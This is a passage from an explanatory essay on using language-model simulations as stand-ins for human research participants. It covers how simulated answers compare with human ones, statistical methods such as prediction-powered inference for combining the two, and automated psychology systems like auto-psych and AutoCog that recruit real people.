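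The coefficients are more informative than the correlation. The size of the gift mattered almost eight times as much as whether it was forced among the simulated followers, but only twice as much among human followers. Most people would already guess that generous leaders have generous followers. The study was about the leader's intentions, and the simulation underestimated their effect by more than half.

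The simulation did get the direction of the effect right. Simulated followers gave more after a leader's forced gift than after a voluntary one of the same size, and so did human followers. This is surprising, since people might be expected to reward a leader who chose to be generous. It is the best evidence in the three studies that a simulation can suggest something worth testing. However, it is only one prediction with two possible answers, so a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

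The human data also cast doubt on Wang and colleagues' suggestion that followers see a low voluntary gift as selfish and punish it, but excuse a low forced one. If they did, the gap in followers' contributions between forced and voluntary gifts should be largest when the leader gives 2 tokens and shrink as the gift grows. Among people, the gap widened at 5 and 8 tokens. Followers may instead have taken a forced gift as a hint from the experimenter. That would fit the widening better, because a forced gift of 8 would raise contributions and a forced gift of 2 would not. The six conditions aren't enough to decide between these explanations, and with about 20 people in each, the widening could be partly noise.

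### The missing variety

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's, which the correlation doesn't show. If this refers to the variance, the standard deviation was about 4.5 to 17 times smaller (the square roots of 20 and 300). Suppose people's contributions in one condition have a standard deviation of 3 tokens, with some people giving nothing and others nearly everything. The simulated followers' contributions would then have a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.7 tokens, and almost all of the followers would give about the same amount.

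This matters even to a researcher who only wants averages, because in many social situations the average depends on the mix of people. In public goods games, many players give if others give. When they see someone contributing nothing, they contribute less themselves, and cooperation declines over the rounds. A group in which everyone gives 5 tokens has the same average as a group giving 0, 5 and 10, but it has no free rider to start the decline.

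Results from repeated games are consistent with this. Bin Tareaf had groups of four simulated players play a public goods game for ten rounds. First-round contributions matched human ones for eight of eleven models, but final contributions matched for none. The missing variety may not fully explain this failure, which a check of only the first round would have missed.

Wang and colleagues recommend using human participants in research on differences between people, unusual behaviour or sensitivity to intentions. That is good advice, and it applies to half of their own question about the leader game. They also note that a larger human sample would have strengthened the comparison, and that their results may not extend to behaviour driven by emotion or culture because they mostly tested behaviour based on reasoning.

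### What a stronger check needs

A stronger check would use a scenario the language model can't have read about. *The PIMMUR Principles* gave six recent models the instructions from published simulations, and the models identified the study's purpose 65% of the time overall and about 91% of the time for public goods and similar games. Recognition was less common in an earlier, smaller review with older models, so the problem may be growing as models improve.

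Language models can respond very differently when they recognise an experiment. In a study by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people judged the length of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer, and about a third of the time they went along with the group. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran a version with language models. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the instructions described an ordinary group task, but did so 83.3% of the time when they named Asch's experiment. When the instructions named the experiment but the task used invented symbols instead of lines, it followed the group 39.2% of the time. Two Llama models almost never conformed in any version. A researcher who ran only the named version with gpt-oss-120B could have concluded that language models are more conformist than people.

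New wording alone may not be enough, because a model can recognise the structure of a game under a different story. Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour was no longer the best choice. In the usual ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In the changed version, a player who refuses gets 40 points, so it makes sense to refuse any offer below 40. Only one of twelve models set its threshold at 40. These were open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the strongest current models may adapt better.

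A researcher could test the leader game in a similar way. If the experimenter multiplied the pool by 5 instead of 1.6, each token would return 1.25 tokens to the player who gave it, so even a selfish player would give everything. Simulated followers who still copied a leader's gift of 2 tokens would probably be repeating a familiar pattern. The researcher would need to run the changed game with people as well, since people don't always maximize their payoffs either.

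The check should also include a simple baseline, chosen before anyone sees the results. For the classrooms, this could be a ranking by one survey variable. For the leader game, it could be followers who copy the leader. For the culture study, it would be Axelrod's copying rule at the same settings, which should take little time to run, since his sample run took 11 seconds on a Macintosh of the time. If the simulation doesn't beat the baseline, the language model has added expense and a new source of error.

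Predictions need to be fixed beforehand and specific enough to fail. "Local convergence with global diversity" fits 65 islands as well as 35. A better prediction would state the expected number of islands after a given number of rounds and how far off the result could be and still count as a match. Bin Tareaf registered a protocol and tested whether simulated results fell within a set margin of published human ones. Before recruiting anyone for the leader game, Wang and colleagues could have registered the simulated effect of a forced gift, 0.104, with a margin of 0.05. The human effect of 0.251 would then have counted as a miss, even though it was in the predicted direction.

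Finally, the researcher should compare the spread of answers as well as the averages. For the leader game, this means reporting how many followers gave nothing, how many gave everything and how many matched the leader, separately for simulated and human followers. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared the whole distribution of housing prices in a simulated market with real rents in Brazil. The two curves peaked in similar places. But the researchers had rescaled both sets of prices to the same range and judged the fit from a chart, so they compared the shapes of the distributions and not the actual price gap between cheap and expensive homes.

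## Combining simulated and human data for valid conclusions

In the leader game, the 120 human players served only to check the simulation. A researcher can instead plan from the start to combine human and simulated answers in a single estimate. The human answers keep the model's errors out of the estimate, and the simulated answers make the estimate more precise. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration and compare it with two other ways of using simulated participants.

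| Approach | Purpose of the human data | Basis of the final conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic validation | To show that the model matched people in a related case | Simulated answers |
| Simulating first, then testing on people | To test the ideas that did well in simulation | Human answers |
| Statistical calibration | To measure the model's error in the study itself | Both, after correction |

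Heuristic validation means treating simulated answers as a substitute for human ones because they matched in a related case. For example, researchers found that models and people behaved similarly in trust games, and proposed using models to study human trust more broadly. This is an argument by analogy, and researchers have rarely tested the analogy. Hullman and colleagues note that in a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one used scenarios that were new to the model.

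Simulating first is safer, because the conclusion comes from a human experiment that would be valid without the simulation. The risk is wasted effort. Suppose 10 of 100 possible campaign messages work, and a researcher can test only 20 on people. A random 20 would include 2 that work, on average. If 80% of the messages that work and 40% of the others pass the simulation, 44 pass (8 + 36), and a random 20 of those include an average of 3.6 that work. If 80% of both kinds pass, the average is again 2. The highest rates that Cui and colleagues found in their replication of 156 experiments, 81% and 83%, are close to this second case, in which the simulation doesn't help.

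Ranking messages by predicted effect should work better than counting significant results, but Hullman and colleagues warn that the ranking will be coarser than it looks. They suggest that laboratories publish their simulated screening results alongside the human results, so that others can measure how coarse the ranking is.

### When simulated answers can replace human ones

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) derives two conditions that must hold for a researcher to put a model's answers directly into an analysis. The derivation makes no assumptions about how the model works.

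One condition is no training leakage, meaning that the study's materials don't overlap with the model's training data in a way that makes the model look better than it is. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 US congressional bills, and it completed 344 word for word. When they told it to ignore anything after the bill's date, it still completed 330, so a researcher can't solve the problem with an instruction.

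A better solution is to use a model whose weights were public before the study's materials existed. Another is to list every scenario of interest, such as all combinations of group size and budget in a game, and collect human answers for a random sample of them. The model's accuracy on that sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios.

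The other condition is that the model's errors leave the estimating equations unchanged. An estimating equation is an equation whose solution is the quantity the researcher wants. For a population mean μ, it is:

average of (answer − μ) = 0

If each simulated answer equals the human answer plus an error, the simulated mean equals the human mean, μ, only if the errors average zero. The simulated treatment effect is right only if the average error is the same in the treatment and control groups. A simulation can therefore give the wrong mean but the right effect, or the reverse, so a researcher has to check the relevant condition for each quantity separately.

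Checking it requires human answers from every group in the analysis, which the researcher hoped to avoid collecting. A record of high accuracy elsewhere isn't enough. Ludwig and colleagues prove that limiting the size of every individual error also limits the error in the equation, but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Only a model that reproduced the human answers exactly would be safe for every possible analysis.

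### How accurate predictions can give the wrong effect

The size of the problem is easy to derive for a regression with one explanatory variable. Let Z be 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for the control group, let Y be a person's answer, and let ε be the model's error, so that the simulated answer is Y + ε. The regression slope is the covariance of Z with the answer (how much the two vary together) divided by the variance of Z:

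slope from human answers = Cov(Z, Y) ÷ Var(Z)

slope from simulated answers = Cov(Z, Y + ε) ÷ Var(Z) = slope from human answers + Cov(Z, ε) ÷ Var(Z)

The last term is the bias. It is zero if the errors are unrelated to the treatment, however large they are.

Suppose half of a sample, the treatment group, sees a charity appeal. In that group 50% would donate, compared with 40% in the control group, so the true effect is 10 percentage points. A model predicts each person's decision and is right 90% of the time in both groups. In the treatment group, all its mistakes turn a "no" into a "yes", so it predicts that 60% would donate. In the control group, all its mistakes turn a "yes" into a "no", so it predicts 30%. The average error is +10 percentage points in the treatment group, −10 in the control group and zero overall.

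Cov(Z, ε) = ½ × 0.1 − ½ × 0 = 0.05

Var(Z) = ½ × ½ = 0.25

bias = 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points

The model is 90% accurate and gets the overall share of donors exactly right (45%), but it triples the effect of the appeal.

The example is extreme because every mistake goes in the least helpful direction. Hullman and colleagues cite a more ordinary case, a 2024 simulation by Naoki Egami and colleagues in which a researcher uses a model's yes-or-no labels in a regression. The labels were 90% accurate, but the estimate was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) likewise concludes, for predicted data in general, that high accuracy does not guarantee valid inference.

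The leader game probably has this kind of bias. The effect of the size of the leader's gift was 0.794 among the simulated followers and 0.491 among people. If both coefficients are in tokens, the difference of 0.303 is the bias term, since the simulated followers' errors grew with the gift.

### Why more agents don't help

A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias. Suppose a treatment has no effect on people, but the model's errors create a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between the groups, a tenth of what researchers usually call a small effect. With n simulated participants in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations, and z is the difference divided by this error.

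| Simulated participants per group | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.063 | 0.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.020 | 1.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.006 | 3.2 |

With 50,000 agents per group, which S-Researcher's engine can run at once, the false effect has a p-value of about 0.002, well below the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.008 to 0.032 and excludes the true value of zero. The smaller simulation would have misled the researcher less, because its wider interval includes zero.

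### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human average and uses the model to adjust it. The researcher asks a sample of people a question and has the model predict each person's answer from their profile. The model also predicts answers for a much larger set of profiles from the same population. For a mean, the estimate is:

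estimate = human mean − λ × (mean prediction for the same people − mean prediction for the new profiles)

Suppose 42% of 500 people support a new tax. The model predicts 60% support among the same 500 people and 63% among 50,000 new profiles. With λ = 1:

estimate = 0.42 − (0.60 − 0.63) = 0.45

- The 0.42 comes from people only. It has no model error, but with 500 people it is imprecise.
- The 0.60 is too high by 0.18. This doesn't matter, because the prediction for the new profiles should be too high by about the same amount and the two errors cancel.
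- The difference between 0.60 and 0.63 suggests that the 500 people happened to include slightly too few of the types who support the tax. The estimate therefore moves up by 0.03.

The weight λ sets how much of this adjustment to apply. With λ = 0.5 the estimate is 0.435, and with λ = 0 it is the human mean. For any fixed λ, the adjustment averages zero over repeated samples because both groups of profiles come from the same population. Even a bad model therefore does not bias the estimate, though it can make it less precise.

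In an experiment, the researcher can apply the same correction to the treatment and control groups and subtract one result from the other. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, a 2026 conference paper, also treats the model's predictions as additional measurements in a randomised experiment rather than as replacements for the participants.

The method also avoids most of the leakage problem. The model's training data can include similar experiments, as long as it doesn't include data from this study's participants.

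### How many people a simulation is worth

The effective sample size is the number of human participants that would give the same precision as the mixed sample. It follows from the variance of the estimate. Let n be the number of people and N the number of new profiles. Let σ² be the variance of people's answers, s² the variance of the predictions and C the covariance between people's answers and the predictions for the same people. Then:

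variance of the estimate = σ²/n − 2λC/n + λ²s²(1/n + 1/N)

The first term is the variance of the human mean. The second is the gain from predictions that track people's answers, and the third is the noise that the predictions add. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ = (C/s²) × N/(n + N)

Substituting this into the variance, and writing ρ for the correlation C/(σs), gives:

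variance of the estimate = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(n + N))

A purely human sample of size m has a variance of σ²/m. The mixed sample is therefore worth:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 − ρ²N/(n + N))

The correlation matters far more than the number of simulated answers, as these figures for a study with 1,000 people show.

| Correlation between answers and predictions | Effective size with 10,000 new profiles | Effective size with unlimited profiles |
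|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,038 | 1,042 |
| 0.35 | 1,125 | 1,140 |
| 0.5 | 1,294 | 1,333 |
| 0.7 | 1,803 | 1,961 |
| 0.9 | 3,793 | 5,263 |

With unlimited profiles, the number of people needed for a given precision falls by the fraction ρ². Likewise, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a model that explains half the variation in the answers roughly halves the required sample.

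The best-known application to social science is by Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*. In a mixed subjects design, the researcher uses these calculations in advance to choose the combination of human and simulated participants that gives the most precision for the budget. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The effective sample size was at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. The formula for a mean lets us work backwards to the correlation:

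ρ² = (1 − 10,000/11,275) × 110,000/100,000 = 0.124, so ρ ≈ 0.35

This is approximate, because the study estimated causal effects, not a single mean. But it shows that running more simulations would have helped little: with the same correlation, even an unlimited number of simulated decisions would have raised the effective sample size only to about 11,400. For 100,000 simulated decisions to double the effective size of the human sample, the correlation would have had to be about 0.74.

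This formula uses the correlation between individuals' answers and the predictions for those same individuals. The 0.85 that Ashokkumar and colleagues found is a correlation between the predicted and actual average effects of many treatments, so it can't go into the formula. The relevant figure is closer to the 0.2 that Toubia and colleagues found for digital twins, which would give a gain of about 4%. If a model gives everyone in a group the same answer, as GPT-4 often did in the snow-shovel survey, its predictions don't improve the estimate for that group.

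A weak model also makes the choice of λ important. If Broska and colleagues had used λ = 1, with a correlation of 0.35 and predictions that varied as much as people's answers, the variance of their estimate would have been 1 − 0.7 + 1.1 = 1.4 times that from the human sample alone. Their 10,000 human decisions would have given the precision of about 7,100, so they would have done better to ignore the simulation.

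*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar term, equivalent sample size, for a different quantity, the smallest amount of training data a conventional prediction model needs to match the language model. This amount can be large even when the gain in precision is small, because the conventional model may predict people just as poorly.

### Two other corrections

Design-based supervised learning starts from the simulated answers and corrects them with human ones. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for studies in which a model labels documents. The researcher has a list of profiles and chooses which of these people to ask, with a known probability for each. The method leaves the prediction unchanged for everyone else. For those who answer, it uses:

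corrected answer = prediction − (prediction − human answer) ÷ probability of asking this person

If the model predicts that someone will give 6 tokens, the person gives 4, and the researcher had a 1 in 10 chance of asking them, the corrected answer is 6 − 2 ÷ 0.1 = −14 tokens. This is an impossible amount for one person to give because the correction also covers nine similar people whose errors the researcher didn't observe. When the researcher averages over the whole list, the model's errors cancel out.

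For a mean with a simple random sample, this gives the same correction as prediction-powered inference with λ = 1. In the tax example, subtracting the measured error of 0.18 from the simulated 0.63 again gives 0.45. The advantage is that the sampling probabilities can differ, so a researcher who expects the model to be unreliable for Black Republicans can survey more of them and still get a valid estimate for the whole population.

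Plug-in correction uses the human sample to estimate how the model's error depends on the treatment or on people's characteristics, then subtracts the estimated error. In the charity example, the simulated effect was 30 points. A human sample would show that the error was 20 points higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and subtracting those 20 points would leave the correct effect of 10. Hullman and colleagues point out that this correction is unbiased only in large samples and depends on estimating the error accurately.

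Ludwig and colleagues tested a simple version on congressional bills, which trained people had already sorted by topic. They drew samples of 5,000 bills, had language models label all of them, and used the human labels for only 250 in each sample. They then estimated relationships such as whether Democrats sponsor more health bills. Most of the uncorrected estimates were substantially biased. After correction, the estimates were approximately unbiased and more accurate than those from the 250 human labels alone, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Samples with as few as 125 human labels gave similar results.

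These results are better than those for simulated participants, probably because the task is easier. Trained readers mostly agree on whether a bill is about health, whereas two people with the same profile often disagree about a tax.

### What limits the gain

Hullman and colleagues report a second application, to two large social surveys with 100 human answers each, where the effective sample size rose by up to 14%. They give three reasons why the gains have been so small: models predict people poorly, people are hard to predict, and the statistical methods don't yet use all the available information.

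Better models can solve only the first of these problems, because people don't always repeat their own answers. The statistical methods are improving. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) proposes using the model's whole predicted distribution instead of a single predicted answer. A 55% chance that a person supports the tax then contributes different information from a 95% chance, although the single predicted answer would be "yes" in both cases.

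Calibration can't fix a bad human sample. It corrects the simulated answers towards the answers of the people the researcher asked, so if they are all psychology students, the result describes psychology students. The same problem arises if some of the "human" answers come from AI. Researchers can reweight an unrepresentative sample, and Hullman and colleagues describe a method that remains valid if either the weights or the model of people's answers is correct. If both are wrong, the estimate can still be biased.

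The human sample also has to be large enough to measure the error. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* finds that its formulas become noticeably inaccurate with fewer than 20 human answers. The leader game had about 20 people per condition, which is close to that limit. The formulas also assume that answers are independent, but players' answers are not independent when they respond to one another over several rounds.

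Once researchers have enough human data to correct the model reliably, many won't need the model for a gain of 13%. Slightly narrower intervals add little to a study that already has enough participants, and calibration makes the study harder to explain. Calibration is more attractive when each participant is expensive and precision matters, as in research on health interventions, or when the researcher wants to estimate an interaction, which usually requires a much larger sample than a main effect.

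### The case for simulation as a cheap estimator

Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, argues for much larger savings. Yang proposes using people to test whether the model is good enough and, if it passes, taking the estimate from simulated answers. Yang supports this with a mathematical argument that if the model learned from data that represent the target population, its estimates of group averages approach the true averages, apart from a bias that more training data of the same kind can't remove. Yang acknowledges that this assumption about the training data is the one most likely to fail.

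The validation rule has several steps:

1. Collect at least 500 pairs of human and simulated answers to the same prompts, with at least 50 pairs in each condition.
2. Have at least 100 people check that the prompts convey the intended conditions. Stop if more than 5% of the prompts are misread.
3. Estimate the model's bias, and the variance of its answers relative to people's. Stop if the bias is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, or if the simulated variance is more than 10 times the human variance.
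4. Calculate the number of simulated answers needed, which increases with the bias and the variance, and generate them.
5. Test whether the simulated effect is equivalent to the human one, meaning that they differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. Reject the simulated estimate if the test fails.

In Yang's main example, a survey with two conditions needs 1,000 people in each to detect an effect of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which costs $16,000 at $8 per person. The alternative uses 500 people for calibration and 3,246 simulated answers at $0.002 each. It costs about $4,006, or 75% less. Statistical calibration with a correlation of 0.35 and 20,000 simulated answers per condition would need about 880 people per condition and would save about 11%.

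Most of the extra saving disappears if the researcher applies the last step properly. The figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.4 for the answers, assuming the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 250 people per condition, the standard error of the human effect is 0.4 × √(2/250) = 0.036. Passing the test at the 5% level would then require a margin of at least 1.645 × 0.036 = 0.059, even if the simulated and human estimates were identical. That is larger than the effect under study, which is 0.05. Yang suggests a margin of 0.01 for scales like this one, which would take almost 8,700 people per condition, far more than measuring the effect directly.

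Another weakness of the stopping rule is that it uses the model's average bias across conditions. If the model is 0.03 too high in one condition and 0.03 too low in the other, the average is zero and the study continues, but the estimated effect is wrong by 0.06. The charity example shows the same pattern. Yang recommends also checking the bias in each condition. The equivalence test should catch an error this large unless the margin is well above 0.06.

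The proposal still has useful parts. It requires human data from the study itself, which is stricter than most heuristic validation, and it states in advance what would make the researcher abandon the simulation. It also excludes some uses, including safety-critical decisions, treatments unlike anything in the training data, and research into why people behave as they do. But a researcher who has collected 500 paired answers can also use them for statistical calibration, which corrects the bias instead of testing whether it is tolerable.

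### What the researcher still has to decide

An agent can calculate λ and the corrected estimate, but the quality of the correction depends on several earlier decisions that can't be settled from the data.

The researcher has to decide which human measurement to treat as the truth. In the leader game, people could play for real money or say what they would give in an imaginary game. Calibration works equally well with either, but real play corrects the simulation towards what people do, and the imaginary game corrects it towards what they say they would do. The researcher also has to define the population and find a way to sample from it. If the profiles for the simulation come from a national survey and the human participants from a crowdsourcing site, the predictions for the two groups don't cancel as they should.

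Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large Language Model Hacking* that the choice of model and prompt can also introduce systematic and random errors into later results. Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines as good or bad news, with nine prompts each, and estimated how the labels related to share prices. Changing only the model or the prompt could reverse the estimated relationship. Without human data, a researcher could choose whichever combination gave the preferred answer.

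With calibration, all combinations of model and prompt estimate the same quantity, so researchers have less to gain from searching among them. But the corrected estimates still differ by chance, so researchers should choose the model and prompt before seeing the main results. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using human data to find the combination with the smallest bias, but reusing the same answers for the correction would make the model look better than it is. It is safer to divide the human sample, using one part to choose the prompt and the other to correct the estimate.

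Finally, the researcher has to decide whether to use simulated participants at all. A pilot can help, but a small one gives only a rough estimate of the benefit. If 100 people's answers have a correlation of 0.35 with the predictions, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.17 to 0.51. The gain in effective sample size could then be from 3% to 35%, even with unlimited simulated answers.

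## Automated studies that recruit real people

A researcher who decides against simulated participants can still automate most of the other work. Prystawski and colleagues built auto-psych to study why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. Its agents do nearly everything between the research question and the final theory, but human participants give all the responses.

A fair coin produces HTHTHTHT exactly as often as HTTHHHTH, yet the first looks less random. Prystawski and colleagues gave the system four explanations from the psychological literature to start with:

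- People notice long runs and repeating patterns, which make a sequence easy to compress.
- People judge whether a fair coin or some more regular process is the likelier source.
- People check whether the longest run is typical of what a fair coin produces within a limited memory span.
- People compare the sequence with a mental prototype of randomness.

Each theory is a short program that takes two sequences and returns the probability that a person will pick the left one as more random.

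### One round of auto-psych

The system has an outer loop, which runs experiments, and an inner loop, which improves the theories between them. One round of the outer loop has four steps:

1. From the second round on, a theorist agent adds at least one new theory, first as a hypothesis in plain English and then as a program.
2. A design agent writes 100 to 300 pairs of sequences, and software selects the 32 or so that should best tell the theories apart.
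3. An implementation agent builds the web experiment, publishes it and recruits 40 people through Prolific.
4. The inner loop fits the theories to the answers and revises them. The best theory it finds joins the set for the next round.

The selection in the second step uses expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. If H is that uncertainty, measured in bits, then for each pair of sequences:

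expected gain = H before the answer − average H after the answer

Suppose two theories are equally likely to be right, so H is 1 bit. For one pair of sequences, the first theory predicts that 90% of people will choose left and the second predicts 10%. After one answer, one theory is 90% likely to be right and H falls to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. If the predictions for a second pair were 60% and 40%, the gain would be 0.03 bits, so it would take about 18 answers about that pair to learn as much as from one answer about the first. If both theories predicted 70%, the gain would be zero.

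The zero shows a weakness of the method. If both theories predict 70% and the truth is 30%, testing that pair would show that both are wrong, but the software has no basis for choosing it. Expected information gain identifies the best experiment for comparing the theories already in the set, while the inner loop has to find what they all miss.

In the inner loop, the software fits each theory to the answers collected so far and scores how well it predicts answers left out of the fit, with a small penalty for longer programs. A critic agent then proposes eight statistics on which the best theory might fail, such as how often people choose the sequence that alternates more. The software simulates data from the theory and reports any statistic on which the real data differ significantly from the simulated data. The theorist agent uses these failures to write new theories, and the loop repeats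 once.

The critic doesn't correct for running eight tests. If the tests were independent, even a perfect theory would fail at least one of them 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). A false alarm does limited harm, because it only prompts the theorist to propose another theory, which still has to predict the answers better. But after enough proposals, one may predict better just by fitting quirks of this sample.

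### What the agents found

Prystawski and colleagues first tested the system on answers simulated from a known theory, which they had left out of the starting set. They did this with each of the four theories from the literature and with four "alien" theories that no psychologist would propose, such as one in which more heads look more random. On average, the system came closer to the true theory than the best remaining starting theory did. It recovered theories less reliably without the inner loop. The alien theories are the more convincing test because a language model can't have recalled them from the literature.

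They then ran the system three times with people, for three rounds each. All three runs produced a theory that fitted better than the starting ones, though the third barely did. This is how well the theories explain the differences between pairs of sequences in the combined data:

| Theory | Origin | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a prototype, with an adjustable penalty for large departures | Run 1 | 66% |
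| Accumulated evidence, discounted by distance from a prototype (two versions) | Run 2 | 65% and 64% |
| Fair coin or regular process, with a penalty for too even a balance of heads and tails | Run 3 | 59% |
| Fair coin or regular process | Literature | 56% |
| Prototype | Literature | 51% |
| Compressibility | Literature | 32% |
| Longest run in memory | Literature | 31% |

No theory is likely to explain much more than 80%, because the average answers to each pair are noisy. The best theory compares a sequence's share of heads and its rate of alternation with those of a prototype. HTHTHTHT alternates at all seven opportunities, while HTTHHHTH alternates at four, which is presumably closer to what people expect of a coin.

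To check for overfitting, Prystawski and colleagues refitted each run's winning theory to the data from the other two runs. The first run's winner explained 60% of the variation in those data, compared with 50% for the best theory from the literature. The theories from the second run did similarly well. The third run's winner did only slightly better than the simple prototype theory, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

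The improvement in prediction seems real, but the explanation is less settled. Two runs produced the theory that people compare sequences with a prototype, and the third produced the theory that they reason about where a sequence came from. The winning theories make such similar predictions that researchers can't use these data to choose between them. All of them are fairly small changes to the starting theories. A researcher who had run the system only once would have seen one explanation, with no sign that another run would give a different one.

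### A discovery tested on new people

AutoCog, the system in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, goes further towards confirmation. Participants use several experts' ratings to choose the better of two products, knowing how reliable each expert is. Each of two competing theories has an agent that proposes an experiment whose results should favour that theory. Before recruiting anyone, the software simulates both theories to check that 25 participants would be enough to tell them apart.

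AutoCog's developers also tested whether the choice of experiments matters. They simulated participants who followed one of three known strategies and replaced the agents' experiments with random ones. With random experiments, the system recovered a standard strategy in all three attempts but never recovered two unusual ones, repeating the previous choice and relying on the least reliable expert. With the agents' experiments, it recovered the first of these unusual strategies in all three attempts and the second in two of three. The numbers are small, but they suggest that well-chosen experiments help most when participants follow an unusual strategy.

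With human participants, the system concluded that people respond less and less to each extra point in a rating. The researchers then preregistered a test and recruited 150 new people. When one product had a one-point advantage low on the scale (1 against 0) and the other had an equal advantage higher up (5 against 4), people chose the first product 58% of the time. In another test, the researchers moved the same ratings up the scale, which should have weakened people's preference. The preference fell from 77.4% to 74.5%, which was significant only in a one-sided test.

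The paper calls the finding a new and confirmed fact about how people decide. It is fair to call the main pattern confirmed, since the new participants had no part in producing the theory. Calling the finding new is more generous because, as the paper points out, diminishing sensitivity is a central idea of prospect theory, the standard psychological account of risky choice.

### What recruiting people fixes

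Using real participants removes the errors of simulated ones, such as stereotyped or overly uniform answers, so the data need no statistical correction for them. It doesn't remove errors in the design. Every auto-psych participant answered the same question, "Which sequence looks more random?" If some people took "random" to mean "messy", all nine experiments would contain the same misunderstanding, and the agents would build theories to explain it. Running more rounds with the same wording wouldn't help.

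The samples were also narrow. Auto-psych recruited Prolific users in the United States who spoke fluent English and whose work in earlier studies had nearly always been approved. The theories may describe only how practised survey-takers see coin flips. Checking a theory against the other two runs doesn't test whether it applies more widely, because they drew on the same pool.

AutoCog's software checks that the program for an agent's theory runs and predicts the data, but not that the program works the way the verbal theory describes. A reader could therefore accept the verbal explanation because a program that works differently predicted the data.

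### What it cost and what people still did

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, built by the company Explore Science, that produced three papers on memory and mental imagery from one online experiment.

| System | Participants | Payments to participants | Who started recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto-psych | 40 in each of 9 experiments | $1 each, about $360 in total | An agent |
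| AutoCog | 25 in each of 20 experiments | $0.80 each, about $400 in total | The software |
| Wehr and colleagues | 288 in one experiment | About $4,500 in total | A person |

The language models in Wehr and colleagues' system cost about $114 per paper, so participants accounted for more than 90% of these costs. Automation makes the design and analysis nearly free, but each participant's answer costs as much as before. Automation does save time, and data collection took 25 to 48 minutes in each of auto-psych's experiments.

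"Fully automated" fairly describes each run, but people made many decisions beforehand. For auto-psych, they chose the question, adapted the starting theories, wrote the instructions that participants read, and built a strict template for the web page. AutoCog's developers set the task, the starting theories and the limits on every experiment. In the study by Wehr and colleagues, people supplied two ready-made tasks and a questionnaire, checked the settings before launch, and monitored messages from participants.

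Humans also checked the agents' work afterwards. Because of an editing mistake, auto-psych's implementation agent received two conflicting templates. Only one randomized which side of the screen each sequence appeared on. Without randomization, a preference for the left button could have been mistaken for a preference for a sequence. The agent always used the template that randomized sides, but Prystawski and colleagues knew this only because they read its code.

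### Approving experiments that don't exist yet

Before a university study recruits anyone, an ethics board normally reviews what participants will see and do. When an agent runs a series of experiments, the materials for the third depend on the results of the second, so nobody can submit them for review at the start.

Auto-psych avoided most of this problem by varying only the coin sequences between its experiments, which all ran under one Stanford ethics protocol. There are 510 sequences of one to eight flips, and none could upset anyone. An ethics board can approve a set of experiments this way without seeing each one, as long as all of them are acceptable. AutoCog has a software check that rejects any design outside its limits, which is a good way to enforce such an approval.

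This doesn't extend easily to the rest of social science. If an agent writes stories about workplace harassment, no board can inspect every story it might write. The board could instead approve a topic and a few examples, and require a person to read each new story before participants do.

Ethics boards, universities and funders seem to have published almost nothing on experiments that agents design as they go. The closest guidance covers AI in human research more generally. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* asks researchers to state whether an AI system is static, adaptive or subject to limited human oversight, and requires approval before they change how they use AI. It excludes AI tools used for project tasks such as developing a protocol, but covers AI whose outputs inform study activities. An agent that designs the next experiment both develops a protocol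 and informs study activities. It would make sense to treat the agent as covered, since its work reaches participants without a researcher rewriting it.

Guidance from the University of Washington, which applies only to medical research, warns that the risks of adaptive AI may not be foreseeable when a study starts. The university's ethics board reviews an AI system's development one stage at a time, and researchers must apply again before the next stage. Staged review would be excessive for a coin-flip experiment, but a board could do something similar for a risky series of agent-designed experiments, approving two or three rounds and asking to see the results before it allows more.

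An agent could also draft the ethics application. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* argues that AI should never make the final decision on an application, and that people must be in charge as well as "in the loop", so that someone is accountable. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* calls the danger a "responsibility gap", in which an error causes harm and no person is clearly responsible. A simple start would be to name one researcher who is responsible for every experiment in the series.

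### Consent, distress and money

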